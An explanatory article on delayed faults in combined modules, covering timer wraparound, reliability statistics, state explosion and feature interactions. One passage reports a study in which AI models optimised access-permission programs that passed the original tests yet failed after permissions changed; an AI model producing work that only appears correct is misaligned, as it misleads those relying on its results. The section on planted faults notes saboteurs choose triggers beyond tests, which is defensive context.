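# Delayed faults in combined hardware and software modules, and why whole-system testing misses them

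## What a delayed fault is, and how modules and systems are tested

Almost every computing system includes parts that its maker didn't build. The maker of a car or an infusion pump, for example, writes some of the software but gets other parts from suppliers, such as an operating system, a network library or a processor design. Each part is a module, which means it is built separately and has a defined interface. The finished product is a composed system. Engineers test modules alone, then in groups, then all together, and ship the product when the tests pass.

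A delayed fault is a defect that survives testing because its effect appears only after the system has run for a long time, on a certain date, or after someone changes a different part of the system. The module that causes the failure may have worked for years, and it can fail on a day when nobody has changed it.

### Faults, errors and failures

In everyday speech, "bug", "error" and "failure" mean much the same thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions that distinguish them. A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is an incorrect part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. In this taxonomy, state includes everything the system remembers at one moment, in registers, memory and files,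 as well as its connections and physical condition.

Lecture notes in San José State University's *Testing Overview* give a small example of a failure, an error and a fault. A program averages 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 and prints 10 instead of 12. The failure is this wrong output. The error is the running total inside the program, which is 50 instead of 60 and is invisible to users. The fault is the step that adds the last number without carrying the 1.

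A fault can lie dormant because no input has yet set it off, and even when it causes an error, the error may not lead to a failure. The program may overwrite the wrong value before using it, or the value may sit in memory for months without affecting anything a user sees. A latent fault is one that has not yet caused a failure, and its trigger is the condition that makes it cause one. The delay can therefore come before or after the error. A delay after the error makes the cause harder to find. Grottke and Trivedi (2007), in *Fighting Bugs*, point out that repeating the last few steps before such a failure may not reproduce it, because the step that caused the error came much earlier.

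In a composed system, the sequence continues across module boundaries. When module A delivers a wrong value to module B, A has failed, and that failure is an external fault for B. B may correct the value or store it for later. The whole system fails only when an error reaches its outer interface.

### What each kind of test observes

Testing a system means giving it a stimulus and looking at the response. The oracle is whatever decides whether the response is right. It can be a list of expected outputs, a formal specification, an older version of the program, or a person who knows what the answer should look like. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines stimuli broadly enough to include configuration settings, database contents, sensor readings, and resetting the system to its initial state. Testers like to begin with a reset because it makes results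 repeatable. But a reset can hide delayed faults, because it clears the system's accumulated state, which is often the trigger.

Testers divide their work into levels, but they do not all divide it the same way. ASTQB, a certification body for software testers, lists five levels in *2.2 Test Levels and Test Types*, from component testing to acceptance testing. Pretschner and Gregor's *Understanding Integration Testing* (2023) describes the levels as logical claims, which makes it easier to see what each one leaves out.

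A module test (or unit test) checks whether I ⇒ S, where I is the module's implementation and S is its specification. The arrow means that the specification allows everything the implementation does. To run the module alone, the tester replaces neighbouring modules with stand-ins, known as mocks or stubs, that return prepared answers, and then observes the module's outputs.

An integration test connects two or more real modules and checks whether I₁ ∧ I₂ ⇒ H, where H describes how the modules should behave together. Pretschner and Gregor's main point is that H is almost never written down. The tests are usually the only record of it, so they cover only what the testers thought of. Two modules can each satisfy their own specification and still fail as a pair, with neither one to blame. This typically happens because both specifications left something open, such as a message format, a time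 limit, or the number of bits in a value, and the modules' developers settled it differently.

A whole-system test, or end-to-end test, runs the complete assembly and checks its outputs against the requirements. Its strength is realism. In *Larger Testing*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, Graves explains that unit tests deliberately exclude real networks, data and neighbouring components, and so miss the faults that come from them. But whole-system tests are slow, and the number of distinct scenarios can grow exponentially with the number of parts. They also check only the outer interface, so they miss any error that has not yet reached it. Pretschner and Gregor add that testing at any level can disprove one of these implications but in practice can hardly ever prove one.

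### Routes to late failure

The most familiar route to a delayed fault is accumulated state. A counter climbs until it runs out of digits, or a program rounds a number slightly wrong thousands of times an hour. Avižienis and colleagues call this gradual build-up of errors software aging, and their examples include accumulating round-off and memory and file locks that a program never releases. Under test, a counter gives correct results until it overflows, whereas a rounding error is present from the start but too small to notice. For example, a clock that runs slow by one part in a million loses less than a tenth of a second in a day and about 2.6 seconds in a month. A restart usually clears both the counter and the accumulated rounding error.

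Restarting a system does not prevent a fault triggered by a calendar date. On Unix systems that store the time as a signed 32-bit count of seconds since 1970, the count will overflow on 19 January 2038. GPS, the satellite navigation system, numbers its weeks with ten bits, so the number returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. Ryan and Evan's *We Found a Ticking Time Bomb in macOS TCP Networking* (2026), an engineering report from the messaging company Photon, gives both examples. A date fault can make every copy of a system fail at once, but a tester who suspects one can check for it by setting the clock forward.

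A fault triggered by a rare input does not depend on the system's age. The unusual combination of circumstances that triggers it could occur in the first hour, and a long run only gives it more chances to occur. Avižienis and colleagues judge that most of the faults left in large, complex software after development are of this kind, with triggers that depend on complicated combinations of internal state and outside requests and are hard to reproduce.

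Physical wear is different because the fault may not exist during testing. Materials deteriorate, so a chip that was sound when it left the factory can develop a defect in service that no earlier test could have found. To the owner, this looks the same as a design fault, because in both cases the device passed every test and later failed.

The last route is a change elsewhere. Suppose a team tests its module against a mock of a neighbouring module, and the neighbour's developers later change the real module. Graves notes that if those developers cannot see the test, they get no signal that it needs updating. The test then keeps passing against an outdated mock. The change can also be to configuration rather than code, and configuration changes are the leading cause of Google's major outages. In a volatile system, one whose modules, settings or surroundings change often, a test result may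 apply to an arrangement that no longer exists.

### Accidental and planted faults

Most delayed faults are accidents. A planted fault is one that somebody put in on purpose, and engineers call a planted fault in a chip design a hardware Trojan. Software examples include logic bombs and timing bombs, harmful code that stays dormant until a chosen event or time. A fault can also come from a deliberate choice that isn't malicious, such as a designer picking a small counter to save memory. Avižienis and colleagues observe that people often recognise such a choice as a fault only after the system has failed.

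A tester has little hope of telling an accidental fault from a deliberate one. The test compares outputs with an oracle, and a system with either kind of fault gives correct outputs until the trigger occurs. Reading the code does not settle the question either, because a competent saboteur would make the fault look like an ordinary mistake.

The important difference between accidental and planted faults is what triggers them. Accidental faults tend to have triggers that an experienced tester can guess, such as the largest value a number format can hold, a leap day or a full disk. Someone planting a fault can consult the test plan and choose a trigger the tests won't reach, such as a running time longer than the longest test or an input nobody would try. A good record of catching accidental faults is therefore weak evidence that testing will catch planted ones.

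### Two modules and a timer

Module A is a clock that counts the milliseconds since the system started. It keeps the count in a 32-bit register, which can hold 2³², or 4,294,967,296, different values. After that many milliseconds, which is 49 days, 17 hours, 2 minutes and 47 seconds, the register returns to zero. Microsoft's *GetTickCount function (sysinfoapi.h)*, the manual page for a real Windows clock function, warns programmers that the count returns to zero after 49.7 days of continuous running.

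Module B sends requests over an unreliable link and resends any request that gets no reply within five seconds. To measure the five seconds, B reads A's register every millisecond and keeps its own copy of the latest time. B's author knew that readings sometimes arrive out of order, so he or she added a guard that ignores any new reading smaller than the stored one. The guard is sensible as long as the count in A's register never falls.

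| Moment | A's register | B's stored time | Does B resend after a lost reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour after the start | 3,600,000 | 3,600,000 | Yes |
| End of a three-day test | 259,200,000 | 259,200,000 | Yes |
| One minute before the return to zero | 4,294,907,296 | 4,294,907,296 | Yes |
| One minute after the return to zero | 60,000 | 4,294,967,295 | No |

On day 50 the register goes back to zero, and B discards every reading from then on, so its stored time freezes. That is the error, but it has no visible effect while replies keep arriving. When the link drops a reply, B waits forever for five seconds to pass on a stopped clock. If the link loses a few replies an hour, the failure comes within the hour. Ryan and Evan traced a networking failure in Apple's macOS to a guard of almost the same form.

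Both modules passed their tests. A's testers checked that the count rises by 1,000 every second and that the register, when loaded with its largest value, goes to zero on the next tick, as described in the manual. B's author tested B against a mock clock whose readings sometimes came out of order but whose count never went back to zero, because the author believed clocks behaved that way. The integration test connected the two modules, cut the link a minute after start-up and confirmed that B resent on time. Either a wider register in A or a different calculation in B would fix the fault. B could subtract the start time from the current time modulo 2³², which gives the right interval even across the return to zero.

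An AI model can write module B, B's tests and the mock of A in a single pass, so one wrong assumption about A can go into all three. Graves describes the human version of this problem at Google, where almost all unit tests come from the engineer who wrote the unit, and that engineer usually did not write the module that the mock imitates.

A three-day test of the whole system covers 6% of the time it takes the register to return to zero. Each run begins with a restart, which sets the register to zero, so ten runs would all cover the same first 6% and never reach the return. The test would have about a 6% chance of including the return only if the team began it at a random point in the machine's uptime, without restarting.

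In service, a monthly restart hides the fault indefinitely, because the register never gets past 63% of its range. The operators may not know that the restart is protecting them. The Los Angeles Times reported in *FAA to Probe Radio Failure* that an American air traffic radio system depended on a reset every 30 days and shut down after a technician missed one.

A tester who suspects the counter does not have to wait 50 days. Microsoft starts the count about 49 days ahead in debug builds of Windows, which are meant for finding faults, so that it returns to zero within a day or so. Tim (2003), a Linux developer, wrote a patch that made the kernel's 32-bit tick counter return to zero five minutes after start-up. According to a mailing-list exchange with the kernel developer Jens Axboe, an early return like this exposed a storage driver fault that would have stopped 64-bit machines after 49 days.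 A formal proof can cover every value of the register without running anything.

All of this depends on knowing how the counter behaves, and the manual can be wrong. A Microsoft support article describes a second, unrelated defect in the same Windows clock function. In 32-bit applications on Windows 8 and later, the count also drops to zero after roughly 776 days, from a value well short of the maximum. Microsoft fixed this in version 24H2 of Windows 11. Without that fix, a module B with the corrected subtraction would handle fifteen ordinary returns to zero correctly, and then calculate that 18.6 days had passed when almost no time had.

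## Statistical theory: what a long run without failure can show

Suppose a finished system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure. Its maker would like to use this record to predict future reliability, such as the chance of another 1,000 hours without a failure. Two papers from 1993 showed how little a failure-free record proves when the reliability requirement is very strict. Their calculations assume a constant failure rate, and a delayed fault breaks that assumption.

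Civil aviation's best-known requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating at this rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

### A fixed chance of failure per input

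Software does not wear out, and a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur. Chance comes in because nobody knows when they will arise. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, built a simple model on this idea at NASA. A control program runs many times a second and takes a new input each time. Let p be the probability that it fails on any one input, and suppose that p never changes. The chance of handling n inputs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If K inputs arrive per hour, then n = Kt after t hours. Because p is tiny and n is large, the result is very close to

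P(t) = 1 − e^(−Kpt)

The product Kp is the failure rate per hour, and it is the same on the first day as on the thousandth.

Suppose a system must have at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, the mission contains 360,000 inputs, so p can be no larger than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that limit, the average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing several copies at once divides the expected wait by the number of copies. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a team should expect to wait for a single failure.

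| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ hours (1.14 million years) |
| 10 | 10⁹ hours (114,000 years) |
| 100 | 10⁸ hours (11,400 years) |
| 10,000 | 10⁶ hours (114 years) |

Estimating a failure rate requires at least one failure, and a good estimate requires more. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that a team can rarely test more than ten of them.

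A team can instead run the system for a fixed time and check that it never fails. If the true rate is λ failures per hour, the chance of N hours without failure is e^(−λN). This drops below 5% when λN is about 3, and below 1% when λN is about 4.6. By the rule Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, a team claiming a rate below 10⁻ˣ per hour needs 3 × 10ˣ failure-free hours for 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10ˣ for 99%. The aviation figure therefore requires at least three billion hours.

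Fixing each fault as it appears does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from an earlier experiment on six programs, in which the failure probability fell each time someone removed a bug. For one program, the trend reached the required level only after 23 bugs were removed, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, so the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up only once in 5,000 years of running. A maker also cannot run several separately written programs side by side and multiply their failure probabilities, because such programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

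### Clean hours and prior belief

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after a system runs without failure. They treated the failure rate λ as unknown and used Bayes' theorem to update the observer's prior belief about it (the belief held before the test) with the evidence from the run.

To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they made every value of λ equally plausible. The chance of t₀ clean hours is e^(−λt₀), so after the test the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). For any given λ, the chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all values of λ gives

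P(no failure for a further t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is 50%. The chance falls to 9% for another 10,000 hours and 0.1% for another million. A 50% chance of surviving another billion hours requires observing a billion hours without failure first.

Engineers know something about a system before they test it, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that their flat prior is unrealistic. They therefore asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one example, the observer starts by giving it a 45.8% chance, and the test raises this to 50%. Other priors that lead to the same conclusion start even closer to 50%.

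The test contributes so little because it can barely distinguish good systems from excellent ones. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 hours has a 99% chance of passing a 1,000-hour test, and one that fails on average once in 100 million hours has a 99.999% chance. Because the two are almost equally likely to pass, a pass barely changes the observer's opinion about which one is being tested. Any claim about a million hours must therefore rest mostly on what the observer already believed.

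That belief needs its own evidence, and the obvious source is the maker's record with similar products. But if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the same kind of calculation gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed next time, which is only 92% after ten successes. The calculation also assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

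### When a fault has to reach a certain age

Butler and Finelli knew that a constant p was a simplification. In a footnote, they explained that if p changes over time, a tester must estimate it separately for each age of interest by putting the system into a random state typical of that age and feeding it random inputs. They concluded that if the problem is intractable with a constant p, nobody should expect it to be tractable when p changes.

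Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that the constant p is wrong for most software. They describe a program that increments a 16-bit counter and gives a wrong answer when the counter returns to zero. It succeeds 65,535 times in a row and then fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020. Littlewood and Strigini's formula would then give it a 99.9% chance of surviving one more day, but it would have failed that day.

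The same theorem shows how much a clean run should change the probability of a fault of this kind. Let π be the prior probability that the system contains a timer fault, and let D be the age at which the fault acts. Until then, a system with the fault behaves exactly like one without it. If every copy on test runs for less than D, a clean result is certain whether or not the fault is there, so the probability of a fault stays at π however many copies are tested. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a million copies that each run for an hour, which provide no assurance about the second hour.

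Usually the tester does not know D. Let F(s) be the probability that D is no greater than s. After a clean run to age s,

P(timer fault) = π(1 − F(s)) / (1 − πF(s))

Suppose the prior probability of a timer fault is 1%, and D is equally likely to fall on any day of the first year. After 30 days without a failure, F(s) is 30/365, or 8.2%, and the probability of a fault falls from 1% to 0.92%.

The table compares this with a fault that also has a 1% prior chance but occurs at a constant rate, averaging once every six months. All copies start together and share a design, so they have the same D.

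| Clean test | Chance of a constant-rate fault | Chance of a timer fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy for 30 days | 0.85% | 0.92% |
| 10 copies for 30 days | 0.19% | 0.92% |
| 100 copies for 30 days | below one in a billion | 0.92% |
| 1 copy for 180 days | 0.38% | 0.51% |
| 1 copy for 365 days | 0.14% | 0 |

Testing extra copies quickly rules out the constant-rate fault but doesn't help rule out the timer fault. Running a single copy for the whole year rules out the timer fault completely, though some chance of the constant-rate fault remains. A test report that gives only total hours therefore omits the most important number for delayed faults, the longest time any copy ran without a restart.

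The clean month also leaves the next month no safer. Before the test, the chance that the timer fault would strike in the first 30 days was 0.0822%. After 30 clean days, the chance for the following 30 is 0.0823%. The fault is now slightly less likely to exist, but if it does, it has fewer days left in which to strike, so it is more likely to strike on each of them.

Spreading D evenly over a year is only an assumption. If a saboteur chose a D longer than the longest test, F(s) is zero and the clean run is no evidence that the fault is absent.

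Ladkin and Littlewood defend the statistics, but only under conditions that exclude most of these cases. The software must be "effectively stateless", meaning that nothing left over from earlier use affects the result. The likelihood of failure must be constant, the inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as in future use, and the testers must detect every failure. They discuss a customer who wants to use an operating system for a safety function and has logs of about 10⁸ failure-free hours. The customer cannot just put that figure into the formula, because an operating system keeps its state from start-up to shut-down. Each whole session therefore counts as one trial with one enormous input, and sessions hardly ever repeat exactly.

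Resetting a system can make the statistical reasoning valid again. If a nuclear protection system returns to the same initial state after each use, each use is a separate trial. The same would be true of each 30-day run of a system that its operators restart every 30 days. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, calculate that 4,602 failure-free trials support a failure probability below one in 1,000 with 99% confidence, given realistic inputs and a perfect oracle. So 4,602 copies could complete the 30-day trials in a month. The claim would not cover day 31, so it would lapse the first time someone missed a restart. It also would not cover calendar dates outside the test, and the restart would have to clear everything. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that the Linux kernel deliberately leaves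 part of its memory uncleared at start-up to supply randomness.

### What a change costs

All these calculations assume that the system does not change. Daniels and Tudor write that if someone changes the software, the experiment must start again unless there is a good argument that the change does not affect the earlier data. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies similar reasoning to self-driving vehicles. Each software version needs some road testing of its own, and data from earlier versions is probably unusable for machine-learning components, because engineers cannot explain the models well enough to say which earlier results still apply.

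Taken literally, this requires very long tests. A team that releases a new version every two weeks never collects more than 336 hours of continuous use on any version. An observer with no prior knowledge would give such a version less than a 4% chance of running another year without failure. Regular releases also tend to restart the system, which can hide a counter fault until releases become less frequent.

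Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think it unreasonable to throw away a system's old record after a small change. They note that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, and they call an objection to this rule reasonable. Small changes can greatly reduce reliability, but they rarely do. It is hard to say how much the old evidence is still worth. In 1993, however, Littlewood and Strigini had stressed that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterwards.

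Changes outside the software matter too, because test inputs have to resemble real use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The operating history will usually not include that combination. If it occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match the old ones. They also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

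In a volatile system, a program that passes every test in an up-to-date suite can still fail after the system changes. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), AI models repeatedly optimised programs that control access permissions. Some optimised versions passed the whole original test suite but failed after permissions came to depend on a new condition, although the original programs still worked.

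### Faster tests and the chance of perfection

One reply to the 1993 papers is that computers are now much faster. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) reports tests at the British defence laboratory Dstl of a control algorithm already in service. An ordinary processor core ran 320 test cases a second, with the oracle taking most of the time. At that rate, one core could run 4.61 million tests in about four hours. If none failed, that would support a failure probability of at most one in a million per test with 99% confidence. Some programs are small enough to test on every possible input. But Ashmore accepts that for real-time software the same calculation requires 4.61 million hours of testing.

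Butler and Finelli had already shown that running tests faster than real use helps when inputs are rare. If a system receives only one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test for their 10⁻⁹ requirement falls from over a million years to 16 days. They thought this of little use for flight control, where inputs arrive ten or more times a second. Faster testing suits protection systems that rarely have to act, especially when the requirement is modest. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, experts could not agree that the main software protection system met its original target of one failure in 10,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act). Regulators accepted one in 1,000 after a review of the wider plant, and Bishop and colleagues report that realistic testing later supported that figure with high confidence.

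To reveal a timer fault sooner, a test has to speed up the system's own clock and everything else that changes with age, as well as the inputs. A simulator that did this at 100 times normal speed would cover a year of operation in under four days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that emulators make very large test campaigns feasible, but warn that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. For example, a simulator that models the counter incorrectly could produce a year of clean results that are worthless as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

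Their 2011 review gives more weight to a different quantity, the probability of perfection. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) defines a perfect program as one that will never fail in a specific operating environment. Littlewood and Strigini argue that because good design and formal verification aim to remove all faults, they are evidence about whether any faults remain, and only indirectly about how often the system will fail. The probability of perfection suits delayed faults better than a failure rate does, because evidence that a program has no faults, including timer faults, applies to year ten as well as day one. In the worked case above, such evidence would directly lower the 1% prior, which a month of testing could hardly do. However, a proof covers only a formal description of the system and its surroundings,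 and Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

Daniels and Tudor give a more practical reply, based on the record of civil aviation. Makers of airliner software follow a standard called DO-178C, or its predecessor DO-178B, which prescribes development and checking activities but sets no failure rate for software. Daniels and Tudor write that in nearly 30 years, investigators have not blamed a single hull loss in passenger service on such software failing to meet its requirements. This impressive record includes aircraft in service for decades, but it leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements and the requirements were unsafe. It also reflects a whole industry's practice, with many other safeguards in each aircraft. The record gives good reason to trust this process more than a newcomer's,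 which is one way to justify a strong prior, but it does not show that a particular new module is free of late faults.

### Cautious priors and evidence from older versions

If a reliability claim rests mostly on prior belief, assessors need a way to state that belief without claiming more than they know. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only a few beliefs they can defend, such as 99% confidence that the failure probability per demand is below 10⁻⁵. Many prior distributions fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

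Bishop and colleagues show the effect of this doubt before any testing. If the assessor has doubt x about a bound y on the probability of failure, the worst case is that the system fails with probability y when the bound holds and fails every time when it does not. The overall chance of failure on the next demand is then x + y − xy. In the example, with 1% doubt about a bound of one in 100,000, this is about 1%, almost all of it due to the doubt. Tests without failure soon rule out a system that always fails, but the worst case then becomes a system that fails rarely enough to have passed the tests.

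Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for the worst-case chance that software will handle its next m demands, given its record so far. They still assume that each demand is an independent trial with the same failure probability, and they cite work showing that small departures from this assumption can matter a great deal. A timer fault is a large departure, because its failure probability is zero until age D. The method considers every prior that fits the assessor's beliefs, but all of these priors are about a constant failure probability, so the worst case it finds can still be far too optimistic about delayed faults.

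The same approach can apply evidence from an old version, A, to a new one, B, if the assessor states a confidence that B is no worse than A. However, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, found that using the assessor's beliefs about A as the prior for B gives results that are too optimistic, even if B is certainly no worse.

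For example, suppose A is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one demand in ten. B is an improved version that is perfect if A is perfect and otherwise fails on one demand in 1,000. B then passes 100 tests. An assessor who applies the beliefs about A to B will reason that a one-in-ten fault would almost certainly have caused a failure, and will put the chance of failure on the next demand at about three in a million. The correct figure is about 475 in a million, because B's fault is rarer and 100 tests would usually miss it.

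Salako and colleagues calculated how much the record of an older version, A, can reduce the testing needed for a new version, B. Their reference case is an assessor who wants 95% confidence in a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ and who begins 90% sure that the system is 100 times better than that. Without an older version, the assessor needs 75.5 million failure-free runs. A moderately long record for A can reduce the number of new runs, sometimes to zero. A short record does not help, and as the record becomes extremely long, the number of new runs needed rises without limit. This happens because a longer record is evidence that A is better, which makes "no worse than A" a harder standard for B to meet. The assessor has not ruled out a very good A followed by a bad B, so the worst-case analysis gives that possibility more and more weight as A's record grows.

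*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to a self-driving vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In its example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. When added to 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence in the safety claim from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving would add very little. The vehicle's software stays the same, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

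For delayed faults, the argument depends entirely on the claim that B is no worse than A. If a programmer shortens a counter in B, B will match A in every comparison that ends before the counter runs out. Confidence in the claim therefore has to come from examining the change, because a side-by-side test adds little.

The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that when logs record failures but not their type, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic. A log of total operating hours without restart times has a similar gap, though they did not study timer faults.

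They also describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which a maker deploys self-driving vehicles in stages and uses the safe operation of each stage to support predictions over a limited future period. Staging could help with faults that depend on time since start-up, provided that the early vehicles have always run longer without a restart than the rest. The early vehicles would then fail first, while the fleet was small or there was still time to fix the others. Staging would give no warning of a fault tied to a calendar date.

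## Logical theory: why combined modules have too many states to test

Whole-system tests also miss delayed faults because a system can be in far more states than any test can visit, and combining modules multiplies the number of states. This reason is separate from the statistical argument, which is based on how many hours a system runs and not on its internal workings.

### Counting states

A module with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states, because each extra bit doubles the number. Ten bits allow 1,024 states, and one kilobyte allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶. When two modules are combined, any state of one may occur alongside any state of the other, so two modules with a and b bits have up to 2ᵃ × 2ᵇ = 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ states together.

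For example, a module might contain two counters that start at 0 and advance by one on every tick of a shared clock. Counter A returns to 0 after reaching 15, and counter B returns to 0 after reaching 14. Each counter writes a record to a shared buffer when it reaches its last value, but the buffer has room for only one record per tick. Tested alone, A goes through all its values in 16 ticks and B in 15. Because 15 and 16 have no common factor greater than 1, the pair goes through all 240 combinations before repeating. The counters first reach their last values together on tick 239, so any test that ends before then passes.

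Now suppose A has 2³² values, B has one fewer, and the clock ticks a billion times a second. A tester can run either counter through all its values in 4.3 seconds, but the buffer overflows only after about 585 years.

Random testing is unlikely to find a fault even in a single module if the trigger is specific enough. Suppose a module misbehaves only when a 64-bit input has one particular value. Each random test has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of hitting that value, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. A machine running a billion random tests a second would have less than a 0.2% chance of hitting it in a year, and would need about 400 years for an even chance. Someone reading the code might still spot the comparison immediately, because they wouldn't have to guess the value.

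### Reaching a fault is not enough

Running faulty code does not guarantee that a test will fail. *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) summarises a textbook model by Ammann and Offutt that gives four conditions for a test to reveal a fault. The test must reach the faulty code, the code must corrupt the program's state, the corruption must spread to the final state, and the tester must look at the part that is wrong. Earlier versions of the model required only that the corruption reach the output. According to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019), Li and Offutt added the last condition because an automated test reveals a failure only if its oracle checks for it.

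*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that should add 2 to its input but mistakenly multiplies it by 3. For positive numbers, the program then divides the result by 4 and returns the remainder.

| Input | Value after the faulty step | Value it should have | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
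| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

All three inputs reach the fault, but only input 4 produces a failure. Input 1 corrupts nothing because 3 × 1 and 2 + 1 are equal. Input 5 corrupts the state, but the error doesn't reach the output because division by 4 has only four possible remainders, and 15 and 7 leave the same one.

Hidden corruption of this kind is common. Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, added checks to 395 real faults from open-source Java programs to detect when a test corrupted the state. For every test that failed, about 38 corrupted the state and passed anyway. This happened more often in tests that exercised large parts of a program. Jahangirova and colleagues used the same collection of faults but generated their own inputs. The rate at which corruption failed to show was 0% when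 they tested functions separately (386 faults) and 11.4% when they tested a whole program (132 faults). The 11.4% figure comes from a single program, a JavaScript compressor, and the two studies count different things, so their numbers are not comparable. But both found that corruption is more likely to disappear when the check is further from the fault. Jahangirova and colleagues recommend that system tests also check intermediate steps.

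Abou Assi and colleagues warn that an unrelated change can expose a defect whose error used to disappear. In the example above, suppose another programmer later changes the divisor from 4 to 5. Input 5 then gives 0 instead of 2, and this correct edit appears to have broken the program.

Many teams measure their tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. In the earlier example of the clock and the resending module, every test runs module B's faulty guard within the first second. A coverage report would therefore count the guard as tested, even though it corrupts nothing until day 50.

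### How correct parts make an incorrect whole

Correct modules can also fail together because their specifications contradict each other, as Pretschner and Gregor point out. If one specification requires messages 100 times a second and the other requires them 33 times a second, no pair of programs can satisfy both. Reuse causes a similar problem. A team may connect an old module that calculates with 32-bit numbers to a new one whose specification didn't set a number size and whose author chose 64 bits.

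Teams rarely write down how modules should behave together, partly because there are so many possible groups. Ten modules form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and each group would need its own specification. Usually only the complete system has one. Pretschner and Gregor suggest that testers work instead from a list of recurring integration faults, such as mismatched units, value ranges, timeouts and message orders. Such a list could well include a counter that returns to zero, but it would not include a conflict that nobody has met before.

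Some of the hardest conflicts arise between features that each work as intended. Wayne, in *Feature Interaction Bugs*, describes a real case from a large technology product, retold as the story of a soup company. The company wants to keep out spammers, so it has a rule that nobody may confirm a new account from a throwaway email address. It enforces the rule by refusing such addresses at registration. Later it lets users change their address, even to a throwaway one, on the reasoning that they have already confirmed a real one. Later still, it adds a button that resends the confirmation email, because some of these emails get lost. A spammer can now do the following:

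1. Register with an ordinary address, to which the site sends a confirmation email.
2. Ignore that email and change the account's address to a throwaway one.
3. Press the resend button, so that the site sends a new confirmation email to the throwaway address.
4. Click the link in it, which confirms the account.

In Wayne's story, each feature does what its developers intended, and all the unit tests pass. Removing either the change of address or the resend button fixes the problem. The company takes a year to notice the problem.

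A whole-system test could perform these four steps, but somebody would have to think of them. If a user has ten possible actions, there are 10,000 sequences of four. The test would also have to check the rule about throwaway addresses after a sequence that seems to have nothing to do with registration. Wayne wrote the features and the rule in a formal language and ran a model checker, a program that searches through the possible states of the system described. It found a violation six steps from the start. The search was easy once someone had stated the rule for the whole system instead of for the registration page. In other cases there is no rule to state. If A forwards calls to B, and B has asked not to receive calls, a telephone company has to decide what should happen to a call to A, and it may not realise this.

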